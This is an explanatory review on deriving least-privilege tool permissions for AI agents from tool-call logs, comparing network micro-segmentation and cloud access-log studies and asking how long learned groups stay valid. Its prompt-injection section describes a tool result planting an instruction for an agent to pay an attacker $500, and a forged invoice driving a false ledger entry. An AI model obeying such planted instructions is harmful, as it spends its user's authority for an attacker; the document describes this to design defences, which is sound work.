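# Learning Least-Privilege Security Groups for AI Agents from Tool-Use Logs, and Whether the Groups Stay Valid

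## Least privilege, security groups and tool-using agents

Learning security groups for AI agents means using logs of agents' tool calls to work out which agents can share a list of permissions and what the list should contain. An AI agent here is a language model that can act on other systems, such as by reading mail, querying a database or posting a payment. Anyone who writes an agent's permissions by hand has to guess which actions it will need. Network engineers have the same problem with servers. One of their answers is to watch the traffic, group the machines that behave alike, and then block any connections the machines did not use. This works only if the machines continue to behave much as they did while they were being watched. It is an open question whether that holds for agents, whose models, instructions and tools all change.

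### Least privilege

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for controlling access to stored information. One of them, least privilege, is that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". A program with few privileges does less damage when it goes wrong, and when somebody misuses a privilege, there are fewer programs to audit. Saltzer and Schroeder used an airline to illustrate different levels of authority. A reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the agent can supply. A boarding agent can also print the passenger list for a flight. The airline may want to prevent reservation agents from printing the list, so that a police request for it goes to a manager at the right level.

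Two of their other principles matter when learning permissions from a log. Under "fail-safe defaults", a system allows only the access it lists, which makes mistakes easier to notice. If the list omits something a user needs, the system refuses the request and the user soon notices. If a system instead lists what it forbids and omits something, it allows the access, and in normal use nobody may ever notice. "Complete mediation" means that the system checks every access to every object. If it stores the result of an earlier check to save time, it has to update that result when someone's authority changes.

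### Firewall rules, security groups and zero trust

A firewall filters network traffic using rules. Each rule specifies a source, a destination and a port (the number that identifies a service on the destination machine), and allows or denies matching traffic. Suppose a small company has twenty public-facing web servers, five application servers that run the business logic, and some databases. If it writes a separate rule for each pair of machines, it needs a hundred rules just to let every web server reach every application server.

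A security group is a named set of machines that share one list of permissions. A rule can refer to the group in place of individual addresses, so the hundred rules become one, and a new web server picks up the right rules by joining the group. In the version that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers, the only traffic that reaches a machine is the traffic its group's rules allow. AWS advises customers to use each group for machines with similar functions and security requirements, and to keep the number of groups small because more groups mean more errors. For the example network the rules might look like this:

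| From | To | Port | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | Web group | 80 | Allow |
| Web group | Application group | 8080 | Allow |
| Application group | Database group | 1433 | Allow |
| Anywhere else | Any group | Any | Deny |

AWS's *Building three-tier architectures with security groups* had laid out this pattern by 2010. Microsoft's *Application security groups* gives a similar worked example, but Microsoft's cloud by default lets all machines in the same virtual network connect to each other. The administrator therefore has to add a rule that denies everyone access to the database, and a higher-priority rule that lets the application servers through. If the administrator forgets the deny rule, every machine on the network can reach the database, but everything still works, so the mistake can go unnoticed. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about this kind of silent failure.

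Companies block traffic between their own machines because attackers who take over one machine use it to reach the next, a tactic known as lateral movement. Older networks guarded the outer boundary and trusted whatever was inside. Zero trust is the policy of no longer doing so. In *Zero Trust Architecture*, the standard account from the US standards institute NIST, Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) hold that a machine's location on the network should not be enough to give it access. The system should judge each request on who is asking and in what circumstances, and grant the least privilege that the task needs. They compare the trusted interior to an airport boarding area, where everyone who has cleared security is trusted alike, and recommend making that area as small as possible.

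Micro-segmentation applies this to a network by dividing it into small groups and allowing only listed traffic between them. In the example, an attacker who controls a web server can try the application servers on one port but cannot open a connection to the database. *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, divides the work into four phases: choose the machines, identify their dependencies, write the policy, and deploy it. For machines already in service, engineers can draft the list of dependencies from observed traffic, but CISA tells them to check that the list is complete. It suggests first running the new policy in a permissive mode, which flags violations without blocking them, to find dependencies the engineers missed. Smaller segments leave an attacker less room for lateral movement but take more work to write and maintain.

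CISA expects organisations to revalidate their segments when applications or environments change. Gambo and Almulhem (2026), in *An Explainable Federated Framework for Zero Trust Micro-Segmentation in IIoT Networks*, criticise many existing segmentation schemes for industrial networks for staying fixed while the devices' communication changes.

### How an agent calls tools

An agent works in a loop. A person sends a request, and the software around the model passes it to the model with a list of available tools, each with a description and the inputs it takes. The model picks a tool and writes a tool call, giving the tool's name and arguments. The software executes the call and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then calls another tool or writes its final answer.

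Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) review 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. They define a tool invocation as any request through the model that makes an outside system read, write, compute, transmit or act on information, so looking up a customer counts as well as paying one. They apply complete mediation to agents, arguing that each invocation is the right place to check authority because that is where a plan turns into an effect on the world.

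Many of these calls now use a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). According to the Agentic AI Foundation, Anthropic introduced it in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* distinguishes hosts, servers and clients. The host is the AI application, such as a coding assistant. A server is a program that offers tools, for instance for querying a database. The host runs one client for each server to handle the connection. The client sends a `tools/list` request to find out what a server offers, and a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments to use it. In the documentation's example, a client calls `weather_current` with the location San Francisco and gets back a temperature of 68°F. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, created between November 2024 and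 February 2026, with a growing share built to take actions.

Several details in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 revision, bear on anyone who wants to learn permissions from calls:

- A server's list of tools may change over time, so an agent can meet tools that did not exist when the logging took place.
- The list may also differ according to the caller's authorisation. A server can therefore offer an agent only the tools that its group permits.
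- Tool names need to be unique only within one server. Two servers can each offer a tool called `search`, and a log that holds only tool names will merge them.
- The protocol has no sessions. A server's own log does not by itself tie together the calls that belonged to one run, so the host has to keep that record.

The record of one run, with its request and its tool calls, is a trace. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for software monitoring data, has a format for such records. The sample in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* contains a question about the weather in Paris, a tool call with an identifier, the name `get_weather` and the argument "Paris", and then the tool's reply. An invoice agent's trace, simplified and with invented details, might contain these entries:

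| Time | Server | Tool | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Mail | `read_invoice` | Message 4471 | Harlow Paper, $1,240 |
| 09:14:05 | Suppliers | `lookup_supplier` | "Harlow Paper" | Supplier 88, approved |
| 09:14:09 | Ledger | `post_entry` | Supplier 88, $1,240 | Entry 90213 |

OpenTelemetry makes the field that holds these messages opt-in, so operators who don't enable it limit the rules that anyone can later learn from the logs. Tool names are enough to derive a rule that invoice agents may post to the ledger, but an engineer also needs the arguments to derive a rule that they may post only up to $5,000 and only for approved suppliers.

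### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is the planting of instructions in content that an agent reads, in order to redirect the agent. It is possible because the user's request and the results of tool calls both reach the model as text. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, compare this to an old weakness of computers, which keep programs and data in the same memory. In their example, a user asks for a five-day trip to Paris, and the agent queries a flight-search tool that an attacker has compromised. The search result tells the agent to authorise a $500 payment to the attacker's account, and an agent without defences may do so. An email inbox carries the same risk even when no software is compromised, because anyone can send a message to it. Surapani and colleagues classify prompt injection as a way to bypass authorisation, in which the agent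 follows untrusted content using the user's authority.

Restricting tools helps here because it does not depend on recognising the attack. If the agent that searches for flights has no payment tool, it cannot make a payment even if it follows the planted note. Zhang and colleagues go further and propose creating a new agent for each task, giving it only the data the task needs, and discarding it at the end.

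Least privilege does not prevent misuse of the tools an agent needs for its job. An invoice agent has to post entries to the ledger, so a forged invoice can lead it to post a false entry using only the calls it is permitted to make. Rules on tool arguments, such as requiring the supplier to be on an approved list, reduce this risk but do not eliminate it.

### The proposal in four steps

Suppose a company runs six agents, two each for invoices, customer support and coding, and its servers offer thirteen tools. Every agent can currently call every tool, which makes 78 permissions.

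The company starts by recording. It logs all tool calls for the month of April, its observation window, and finds the following use:

| Agents | Tools that both used | Tool that only one used |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice 1 and 2 | `read_invoice`, `lookup_supplier`, `post_entry` | `schedule_payment` (Invoice 2) |
| Support 1 and 2 | `read_ticket`, `search_help`, `send_reply` | `issue_refund` (Support 2) |
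| Coding 1 and 2 | `read_code`, `edit_file`, `run_tests` | `open_pull_request` (Coding 2) |

No agent touched the thirteenth tool, `close_quarter`.

Next, the company groups the agents. This example has few enough agents to group by eye, but with hundreds, an algorithm would have to compare their call records. The company could instead give each agent its own list, but groups leave fewer lists to maintain. They also help when an agent ran only a few times in April, because the records of similar agents help show what else it is likely to need.

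It then writes the rules. The obvious rule gives each group every tool that any member used, which leaves each agent with four tools and cuts the total number of permissions from 78 to 24.

Finally, it enforces them. A gateway between the host and the servers checks each call against the list for the agent's group and refuses any call not on it. Preferably, the gateway runs in permissive mode for a few weeks first. It can also enforce rules on arguments. The July 2026 revision of the protocol lets a server mark parameters, such as the region for a database query, that the client then copies into the header of the web request. A proxy can read them there without opening the request body.

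### False denials, excess grants and the assumption behind the rules

These permissions can be wrong in two ways. A false denial blocks a legitimate action. For example, the invoice agents have to close the books at the end of June, but the gateway will refuse `close_quarter` because the April log covers no quarter-end. An excess grant gives a group member a permission it does not need. If the April log fairly reflects what the agents need, three of the 24 permissions are excess, because the agents used only the other 21. One of the three lets Invoice 1 schedule payments, which an attacker could exploit by planting instructions in an invoice.

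The company can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. If it permits only the tools that both members of a group used, the total falls to 18 permissions with no excess grants, but Invoice 2 can no longer schedule payments, Support 2 can no longer issue refunds and Coding 2 can no longer open pull requests. A longer observation window would cover the quarter-end, but also more one-off calls that nobody will need again. A log records what the agents did, which may differ from what their work required. If an agent made a pointless call in April, or made one because of a planted instruction, that call enters the list too.

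Saltzer and Schroeder prefer refusals because people notice them, but this reason is weaker for agents than for human users. A clerk who cannot open a file complains. Under the Model Context Protocol, clients should pass tool execution errors back to the model so that it can correct itself and retry. If the gateway reports its refusals as such errors, the agent may find another way to do the task with the tools it still has, and the operator would then learn of the false denial only from the gateway's log.

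Learning groups from logs relies on stationarity, the assumption that agents' later behaviour follows the same distribution as their logged behaviour. Servers can break this assumption too, which is why CISA asks for revalidation, but a database server mostly runs the same program from one day to the next. An agent's model selects tools afresh on every run, and its selections can shift when the vendor updates the model, somebody rewrites the prompt, a server adds a tool or users bring new kinds of work. Zhang and colleagues argue that static, hand-written policies soon become inadequate for this reason, but they do not measure the effect. A company can relearn a learned list with less effort than it would take to rewrite one by hand, provided it knows when the list needs updating.

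It is hardest to know when groups need updating if an agent stops needing a permission. When an agent needs a new one, the gateway refuses the call and logs the refusal. But suppose the company moves its payments to another system in May, and Invoice 2 stops calling `schedule_payment`. Both invoice agents keep the permission, which is now a stale grant, and the gateway logs no refusal because nothing fails.

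## Network studies: grouping machines from their traffic

Network engineers have grouped machines by their recorded traffic since at least 2003. Their studies mostly measure how well an algorithm's groups match the groups a human expert would draw from the same network at the same time, rather than how long the learned groups stay valid.

### From traffic logs to firewall rules

*Unsupervised Learning for security of Enterprise networks by micro-segmentation* (Yousefi-Azar, Kaafar and Walker, 2020) is a short paper that covers every step from logs to rules. Its data came from two networks monitored by ditno, an Australian micro-segmentation vendor that employed Walker. The method is unsupervised, meaning the algorithm receives no examples of correct groups.

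The method first turns log entries into numbers. Some attributes are already numerical, such as how often a machine sends a certain kind of packet. For categories such as the protocol, the method uses one-hot encoding, which gives each protocol its own column and puts a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the rest. The method also drops traffic between the network's machines and unknown outsiders.

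The resulting table has many columns, so the next step compresses it into a shorter signature for each machine, which reduces the computation needed to process large networks. Yousefi-Azar and colleagues suggest two methods. Principal component analysis finds the few weighted sums of the columns that keep most of the variation. A restricted Boltzmann machine, which is a small neural network, can also capture non-linear patterns.

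The grouping uses k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. It places a chosen number of centres among the data points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats until the assignments settle. The user has to choose the number of centres without knowing how many security groups the network needs. Yousefi-Azar and colleagues set the maximum at the number of machines, so every machine could end up in its own group.

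A busy machine produces many more log entries than a quiet one, and one machine's entries may lie near different centres. The method therefore assigns each machine to the group whose centre is closest to its entries on average.

The method writes the rules last. It replaces the two addresses in each logged connection with group names, as with AWS's security groups, and this removes duplicates. Every rule specifies two groups and a service, which prevents the "any-to-any" rules that older methods of generalising firewall rules can produce. The rules also permit connections between machines that never communicated in the log. Some of these will be excess grants, and their number depends on how well the algorithm grouped the machines.

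### Scoring the groups

Yousefi-Azar and colleagues compare the suggested groups with a set of true groups, using three scores. Homogeneity is 100% when no suggested group mixes machines from different true groups. Completeness is 100% when no true group is split between suggested groups. Both use entropy, written H, which measures in bits how uncertain one is about a machine's group:

- Homogeneity = 1 − H(true group, given the suggested group) / H(true group)
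- Completeness = 1 − H(suggested group, given the true group) / H(suggested group)
- V-measure = 2 × homogeneity × completeness / (homogeneity + completeness)

In a network of four web servers and four databases, an algorithm might put the databases in one group but split the web servers into two pairs. Homogeneity is 100%, since no group mixes the two kinds. The three groups hold a quarter, a quarter and a half of the machines, so their entropy is 1.5 bits. Knowing that a machine is a web server leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about its group, and knowing that it is a database leaves none, so the average is 0.5 bits. Completeness is 1 − 0.5/1.5, or 67%, and the V-measure is 80%.

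For security, the two kinds of error have different costs. A mixed group leads to excess grants. A split group does not, but it adds rules to maintain and makes false denials more likely, because each group has fewer records to learn from. Yousefi-Azar and colleagues regard homogeneity as the main security concern and tuned their settings to keep it at about 95% or more. They report these results:

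| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 312 | 232 |
| True groups | 108 | 113 |
| Suggested groups | 175 | 220 |
| Homogeneity | 98.24% | 96.13% |
| Completeness | 84.76% | 80.42% |
| V-measure | 91.07% | 87.56% |

The second network's scores overstate how well the algorithm grouped its machines. With 220 groups for 232 machines, at least 208 machines must be alone in their group, and a group of one is always homogeneous. Putting every machine in its own group would score 100% on homogeneity without any learning. If the 113 true groups were similar in size and every machine counted equally, that trivial grouping would also score about 87% on completeness and 93% on the V-measure, which beats the algorithm. The same calculation for the first network gives a V-measure of about 90%, just below the reported 91%. Real groups are probably less even in size, which would lower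 both estimated V-measures. The paper doesn't report this baseline.

A second set of results covers connections where the log shows only one end. Yousefi-Azar and colleagues used a "network object", a named placeholder, for the missing end. Homogeneity rose to 99.84% in the first network and 97.11% in the second. The V-measure fell slightly in the first, to 90.37%, but rose to 88.41% in the second.

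### The claim that groups remain valid

According to the paper's abstract, a key point is that the grouping is generated only in training and "remains valid during the testing phase". This is best read as a description of the design, in which the groups stay fixed once training ends. A testing phase in machine learning normally uses data that the algorithm has not seen, but the scores above describe the grouping of the logged machines, and the paper reports no test on traffic from a later period.

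The groups stay fixed only until somebody adds a machine. The method then retrains on the old data plus the new machine's data, and the new machine may form its own group. Because k-means recalculates all its centres, retraining could also move existing machines to different groups. The paper does not report how often this happens.

Testing validity over time would not be hard. An engineer could learn groups and rules from March traffic, freeze them, and replay April's traffic against them, counting the false denials and the permissions that no machine used. Repeating the replay with traffic from May and June would show how fast the rules go out of date.

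Joseph (2025), in *Micro-Segmentation Anomaly Detection in Zero-Trust Software-Defined Network Fabrics*, simulated 48 hours of traffic, trained two attack detectors on the earlier part and tested them on the later part. Adding each connection's segment to the inputs of the better detector raised its F1 score, a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms, from 0.92 to 0.95. Joseph fixed the five segments in advance by address range, so the experiment could not show whether learned groups stay valid over time.

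### Grouping by shared neighbours

Other studies group machines by which others they communicate with. *Role Classification of Hosts within Enterprise Networks Based on Connection Patterns* (Tan, Poletto and colleagues, 2026; first published in 2003) defines the similarity of two machines as the number of other machines that both communicate with. In its example, three sales computers use the mail server, the web server and the sales database. Three engineering computers use the same mail and web servers, but a source-code server instead of the database.

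The algorithm starts with the machines that share the most neighbours and works down. The mail and web servers share all six computers as neighbours, so they form a group first. The three sales computers share three neighbours, as do the engineering computers, so each set becomes a group at the next stage. The sales database and the source-code server each form a group of their own, which makes five groups. When the connections are less tidy, a group can include pairs of machines that are not similar, as long as two separate chains of similar machines link any two members.

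This produces too many groups on a real network. If one sales computer never visits the web server, it gets its own group. A further phase therefore merges groups whose neighbours overlap by more than a threshold the administrator can adjust. If the threshold is too low, all four servers merge into one group and all six computers into another. Rules written for those groups would let the sales staff reach the source code.

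Tan and colleagues ran the algorithm on three company networks:

- 110 machines gave 25 groups.
- 3,638 machines gave 137 groups.
- 49,041 machines gave 1,374 groups, in about 35 minutes.

These groups are far coarser than those of Yousefi-Azar and colleagues, so an administrator would have many fewer rules to check. Their accuracy is harder to judge. In the smallest network, the administrator knew the roles of 102 machines, which make 5,151 pairs. The algorithm and the administrator agreed on whether to group the two machines together for 84% of the pairs. Most of that agreement concerns pairs that both kept apart, and putting each machine in its own group would score 77%, though Tan and colleagues consider the 84% a good match. Of the 1,162 pairs that the administrator put together, the algorithm grouped only 452. It also joined 133 pairs that the administrator had kept apart, where a shared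 list of permissions would risk excess grants.

Two of the groups show how logged traffic can differ from the access people need. Four engineering computers were grouped with the sales and management machines because they used the same mail server as the sales staff and never accessed the source code. Tan and colleagues guess that they belonged to engineering managers. If one of those managers went back to writing code, the learned rules would block access to the source-code server. In the 3,638-machine network, the largest group held about 1,500 idle machines whose only contact was with a single host. That host was scanning about 45% of the company's machines, and the company was still investigating why. Rules copied from the log would have permitted the scan.

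In a Windows data centre, nearly every server contacts the domain controller, which handles logins, so two servers that share this neighbour may have nothing else in common. *NetSlicer* (Schiff, Ziv and colleagues, 2018) gives such neighbours less weight. It records each connection with its port and direction, then finds the two least similar machines that use each service. The more those two differ, the less the service counts when machines are compared. The algorithm merges machines that are similar enough, recalculates the weights and repeats until no more merge. The merged sets are tiers, such as the databases of one application, and a final step joins connected tiers into applications.

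Schiff and colleagues tested this on three production data centres, where analysts had labelled 40, 58 and 85 applications. They scored the results with the adjusted Rand index, which corrects pairwise agreement for chance, so trivial groupings like the one described above get no credit. NetSlicer scored highest on two of the networks. On the third, the best score came from a hybrid that kept NetSlicer's tiers but joined them with another algorithm. Most of the algorithms did better in the Linux data centre than in the two Windows ones, where traffic was noisier and almost half the machines stood alone. Analysts who saw the groups said that checking and correcting them would take little time compared with labelling everything by hand. These scores, too, compare groups with labels for the same traffic, and the paper reports no test on a later period.

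### Public clouds

Cloud providers have the same problem on a larger scale, since they can see which virtual machines communicate but usually don't know what the machines are for. *CloudCluster* (Panda, Amjad and colleagues, 2022) recovers the structure of a cloud service from the traffic between its machines. It relies on the tendency of cloud services to follow standard designs, such as running many copies of the same component.

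*Securing Public Clouds using Dynamic Communication Graphs*, by Mani, Hsieh and colleagues, describes periodic summaries of every flow into or out of each virtual machine, a data source suited to grouping machines. A cloud provider can collect these summaries with minimal effect on customers' workloads and use them to draw a graph of which machines communicate with each other, updating it as the traffic changes.

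A later system by Mani, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *Securing Public Cloud Networks with Efficient Role-based Micro-Segmentation*, combines communication patterns in these logs with domain knowledge to infer each machine's role, so that administrators can write rules per role. In a real deployment, it inferred roles significantly more accurately than existing algorithms and was up to 21.5 times more cost-efficient than Apache Flink, a widely used open-source stream-processing system. Mani and colleagues say precise policies are hard to write partly because cloud deployments constantly change. Lower processing costs help by letting an operator infer the roles again more often, but how often this is needed depends on how long a machine keeps its role.

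### How much access segmentation removes

*Towards a Zero-Trust Micro-segmentation Network Security Strategy* (Basta, Ikram and colleagues, 2021) measured the effects of segmentation at a university and a life-care provider. The baseline was a flat network, in which every machine may contact every other. Kaafar and Walker worked on both this study and the k-means study.

| | University | Life-care provider |
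|---|---|---|
| Machines | 300 | 238 |
| Permitted pairs, flat network | 90,000 | 56,644 |
| Permitted pairs after segmentation | 4,045 | 3,007 |
| Pairs with no route between them after segmentation | 5.6% | 27.3% |

Segmentation removed about 95% of the permitted pairs in both organisations, but at the university an attacker who went through other machines could still find a permitted route between more than 94% of pairs. The average route was a little over two steps, so the attacker would usually have to take over one machine on the way. Common services such as backup and login servers stayed connected to a large part of the network.

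For the university, Basta and colleagues also had a scan of known software vulnerabilities. They used it to draw an attack graph, a map of the steps an intruder could take to exploit those vulnerabilities under a given set of firewall rules. Segmentation reduced the number of shortest attack paths from over 1.6 million to 3,455. The shortest of these still took two steps, and the estimated risk of compromise fell by only 20% on average, because segmentation leaves the vulnerabilities in place.

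The comparison covers the network before and after segmentation, but it does not count the legitimate connections that the new rules blocked or track the rules over the months after deployment. A tighter set of rules scores better on every measure in the comparison, even if it stops people from working.

### Matching new groups with old ones

Suppose an administrator reruns a grouping algorithm every month. Each run numbers its groups afresh, so group 12 in May may have nothing to do with group 12 in April, and the names and policies attached to the April groups are left without an owner. Tan and colleagues wrote a second algorithm to match the two sets of groups. It works in four steps:

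1. It removes machines that appear in only one of the two periods, so that arrivals and departures do not distort the comparison.
2. It finds the machines whose connections are exactly the same in both periods, and treats these as fixed points.
3. For each new group, it looks for the old group with the most similar connections to shared neighbours. If a neighbour has changed, it pairs that neighbour with the one in the other period that has the closest number of connections. The new group inherits the old number if the two groups also have a similar average number of connections.
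4. It compares the groups that remain unmatched by their links to neighbouring groups.

If a salesperson and an engineer swap computers, the grouping algorithm moves each computer to the other group, and the matching algorithm keeps each group's name and policy the same. Each computer then has the permissions for its new use. A replacement server likewise takes the place of the old one.

Tan and colleagues tested the matching on the 110-machine network. They swapped the addresses of the two mail servers, replaced another server, removed an administrative computer and added an engineering one. The algorithm matched every new group to an old group and put the swapped and new machines in the right groups. But they made these changes by editing a one-day recording, so the rest of the traffic stayed identical. Two real recordings a month apart would differ in many small ways, and they left harder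 tests to future work.

Matching establishes which new group corresponds to which old one, but it doesn't check whether the old group's rules still suit the new group. For example, if the sales team moves to a new database, its group keeps its number and a policy that still lists the old database.

### How products update their rules

Commercial products have to handle change every day. According to its documentation, VMware's NSX Intelligence analyses traffic over a chosen period, by default the last month, and recommends groups and rules. An administrator reviews the recommendations, edits them if necessary and publishes them.

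The recommendations can already allow more connections than were observed, because NSX tries to reuse existing groups. In an example from VMware, machine 3 connects to machine 1, and machine 1 connects to machine 2, both over SSH, a protocol for remote login. Machines 1 and 2 are in one existing group, and machines 3 and 4 are in another. Only half of the second group took part in the traffic, but that is enough for NSX to reuse the group when the matching threshold is 50%. The recommended rule lets all four machines connect to machines 1 and 2. It permits six connections between different machines, although only two were observed, and gives machine 4 remote access that it never used.

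The recommendations may also miss other connections. Broadcom, which now owns VMware, calls NSX's successor Security Intelligence. According to Broadcom's support article *Security Intelligence(SSP)*, the system may discard records of short or sudden bursts of traffic when the host is busy, and administrators have no counter that shows when this has happened. Broadcom says the system will eventually capture any process that recurs. That is reasonable for an hourly job, but a script that runs once a quarter may go unrecorded even if it runs during the observation window.

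An icon warns administrators when an unpublished recommendation may be out of date. According to VMware, it appears when machines join or leave the selected groups, when the policy's scope or mode changes, or when the status of a machine involved in the analysis changes. These are all changes to the inventory or the settings, so a machine that stays in its group but starts doing different work does not trigger the icon. When the administrator reruns the analysis, NSX deletes the previous recommendation and includes newly detected traffic in the new analysis.

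For rules already in force, NSX looks for "leaked" flows, which are traffic the rules don't cover, and widens the source or destination of an existing rule to include them. As VMware describes the procedure, every change adds access. If the existing rules cover all the traffic, NSX recommends nothing new. Broadcom's *No Recommendation being seen for flows on Security Intelligence* confirms that the analysis considers only traffic that has fallen through to the default rule. A connection that a machine has stopped making produces no such traffic, so repeating these updates can fix false denials but cannot find stale grants.

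Zscaler's *Generating and deploying security policies for microsegmentation*, a US patent granted in 2024, also starts from traffic that the rules would block. It warns that every network changes, so segments that nobody updates become obsolete and possibly dangerous. To avoid repeating the whole segmentation at short intervals, the system watches for communication paths that the current rules block or do not cover. Such paths usually mean that somebody has installed a new application. The system then uses heuristics to assign each path to an existing policy, or shows it to the administrator, who can assign it by hand. A claim in the patent also covers creating a new segment for such paths.

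This is quicker than starting again, and it leaves existing groups unchanged. It also makes security depend on the heuristics, because an intruder trying to reach a new machine also produces an unassigned path. An administrator who checks each path may notice the intruder, but a system that assigns paths automatically could permit an attack that the rules had blocked. As with NSX, this shortcut only handles connections that the rules lack. Removing permissions that are no longer used would take another full segmentation, which the patent allows for but does not schedule.

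## Studies and practice with access logs: cloud accounts, operating systems and agent platforms

An agent's tool permissions resemble cloud permissions more than firewall rules. A firewall rule lets one machine reach another on a port, regardless of what it does there, while a cloud permission specifies an operation and what it applies to, such as reading the files in one storage folder. A tool call similarly specifies a tool and its arguments. AWS's CloudTrail service records who performed each operation, when, and in which region. Researchers have also tested permissions learned from such logs against later activity, which the network studies did not do.

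### Scoring a policy on later activity

*Automated least privileges in cloud-based web services* (2017) reported that policies generated from 4.3 million log events at a small company could significantly reduce excess grants. Sanders and Yue (2018), in *Minimizing Privilege Assignment Errors in Cloud Services*, framed the task as a balance between over-privilege (excess grants) and under-privilege (false denials). They compared three algorithms on 5.2 million AWS log entries. The naive algorithm grants each user exactly the operations that user performed during the observation window. The other two use machine learning, one with labelled examples and one without.

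The patent application *Assigning Privileges In An Access Control System* (Sanders and Yue, 2020) explains how algorithms of both kinds can work. The system treats each user's operations as a document and weights them with a formula from text search, which gives more weight to operations the user performs often and less to those that most users perform. The clustering algorithm DBSCAN then groups users whose weighted lists are similar. It doesn't need the number of groups in advance and can leave unusual users on their own. Each group receives every operation that any member performed, the same rule the company in the earlier example used for its six agents. Sanders and Yue recognise that this gives some members permissions they never used, but consider it useful where false denials matter more than excess grants. *Using Constraint Programming and Graph Representation Learning for Generating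 Interpretable Cloud Security* (2022) criticises group policies in the cloud for the same excess, and adds that policies tend to deteriorate as an organisation changes.

The patent application also describes an alternative to grouping, a decision tree, which learns a series of questions about the user, the service, the type of operation and the day of the week. The tree then predicts whether the user should have each possible permission, so it can grant permissions the user has never used.

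Sanders and Yue noted a year later that the naive algorithm performed well compared with the more sophisticated ones when both types of error counted equally. Easier maintenance and sparse records are therefore stronger reasons for grouping than accuracy is.

Scoring these policies takes two numbers. Suppose the company enforces its 24 learned permissions in May. The agents use 20 of them, and the gateway refuses two others that they need. Recall, the share of needed permissions that the policy grants, is 20/22, or 91%. Precision, the share of granted permissions that the agents use, is 20/24, or 83%. The patent application combines the two in a weighted score:

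F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

A higher β gives more weight to avoiding false denials. Here the score is 87% with β = 1 and 89% with β = 2.

### Sixteen months of cloud activity

*Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies* (Sanders and Yue, 2019) has the most detailed results. Its data cover 38 people at a software company over 16 months from March 2017, and include 4.7 million events across 77 AWS services. The company's policy allowed everyone to do everything, so no restrictions limited which actions could appear in the log.

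The study learned rules that can depend on attributes of a request, such as its region or whether it came from a web browser. If Alice only ever starts machines in one region, for instance, a rule can confine her to that region. The algorithm finds combinations of attributes that recur in the log and turns each into a candidate rule. It scores the candidates as follows:

Score = coverage + ω × (1 − excess)

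Coverage is the share of the remaining log entries that the rule would allow. Excess is the share of all possible requests that the rule would allow without support from those entries, and ω sets its weight. The algorithm keeps the best rule, removes the entries it covers, and repeats until no entries remain.

Sanders and Yue tested each policy on the period immediately after its observation window, then moved the window forward and repeated the process. They rejected the common practice of splitting a log at random because it ignores the order of events. If an employee changes jobs, a random split puts some of the new job's activity in the training data, so the policy appears to predict the change.

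They also replaced precision with the false positive rate, which is the share of unused permissions that the policy grants anyway. In the May example this is 4 out of 56, or 7%. By varying ω, they traced how recall rose as the false positive rate rose, and summarised each curve by the area under it, where 1 is perfect:

| Observation window | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.9963 |
| 15 days | 0.9985 |
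| 30 days | 0.9993 |
| 45 days | 0.9991 |
| 60 days | 0.9987 |

A 30-day window scored best, though the differences were small. Shorter windows gave more erratic results, and longer ones tended to increase both correct and excess grants. The form of the rules mattered more than the length of the window. In a separate comparison, the attribute rules learned from 30 days of data scored 0.9973, while the naive algorithm scored 0.9269 across windows from 3 to 120 days. With 30 days of data, the attribute rules granted more of the needed permissions than the naive algorithm did with 120 days, and fewer unneeded ones than the naive algorithm did with 3 days.

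These scores understate how much the policies would disrupt people's work. Recall here counts every event, so frequent operations weigh more than rare ones. If invoice agents make 10,000 calls in June and the gateway refuses only the one call to `close_quarter`, recall is 99.99%, but nobody can close the books. The company's log contained many rare operations. The average active user performed 66 different operations in the first month and 63 in the last, but 168 over the whole 16 months. The set of active users changed over that time, so the comparison is rough, but a month's log probably misses many operations that a person will eventually need.

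The main experiments had 510 million possible combinations of attributes, so a policy with a false positive rate of 1% still allows about five million combinations that nobody used. Every test began as soon as its window ended, so the scores apply only to freshly learned policies. They support relearning policies often, but they don't measure how a policy performs after six months without an update.

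A window measured in calendar days can also contain the wrong mix of work. According to Sanders and Yue, people may use significantly different permissions on weekdays and weekends. A ten-day window contains between six and eight weekdays, so the patent application suggests counting back until the window holds ten days of the relevant kind. Monthly and quarterly work causes the same problem over longer periods, and the window length needed to record a rare action depends partly on probability.

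### People, programs and agents

Sanders and Yue excluded all events from program accounts because, they explain, those accounts behaved so consistently that it is easy to derive a policy with few errors of either kind from the log. People were much harder to predict, and the number of different operations varied so much between users that its standard deviation exceeded its average. The study supports this difference between people and programs but doesn't measure it, since it gives no error rates for the program accounts.

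An AI agent appears in a log as a program, but how predictable it is depends on its work. An agent that processes every invoice with the same three tools may be nearly as predictable as the accounts that Sanders and Yue excluded. A coding agent that accepts any request from any developer probably behaves more like the 38 people.

*Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies* (D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues, 2024) studies AWS roles, which are identities that people, applications and services take on for particular tasks. The paper's tool starts from an existing policy and tightens it to fit the access log. In one example, teaching assistants may read anything in a storage area called `plclass`. During a trial run they read only files under `plclass/fall/`, so the tool narrows the permission to that folder. They can still read a new student's submission there, which a policy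 listing only the exact files in the log would block.

The test used 11 roles from four accounts that colleagues volunteered, with three months of CloudTrail logs from 2023 and between 65,000 and 322,000 requests per role. The tool removed 76% of the permitted actions on average. D'Antoni and colleagues then learned policies from only the first part of each log and checked them against all of it:

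- With the first 5% of requests, the policies for six of the 11 roles already allowed everything in the log.
- With the first 10%, the policy for one role allowed only 62% of the requests.
- With the first 50%, all 11 policies allowed everything.

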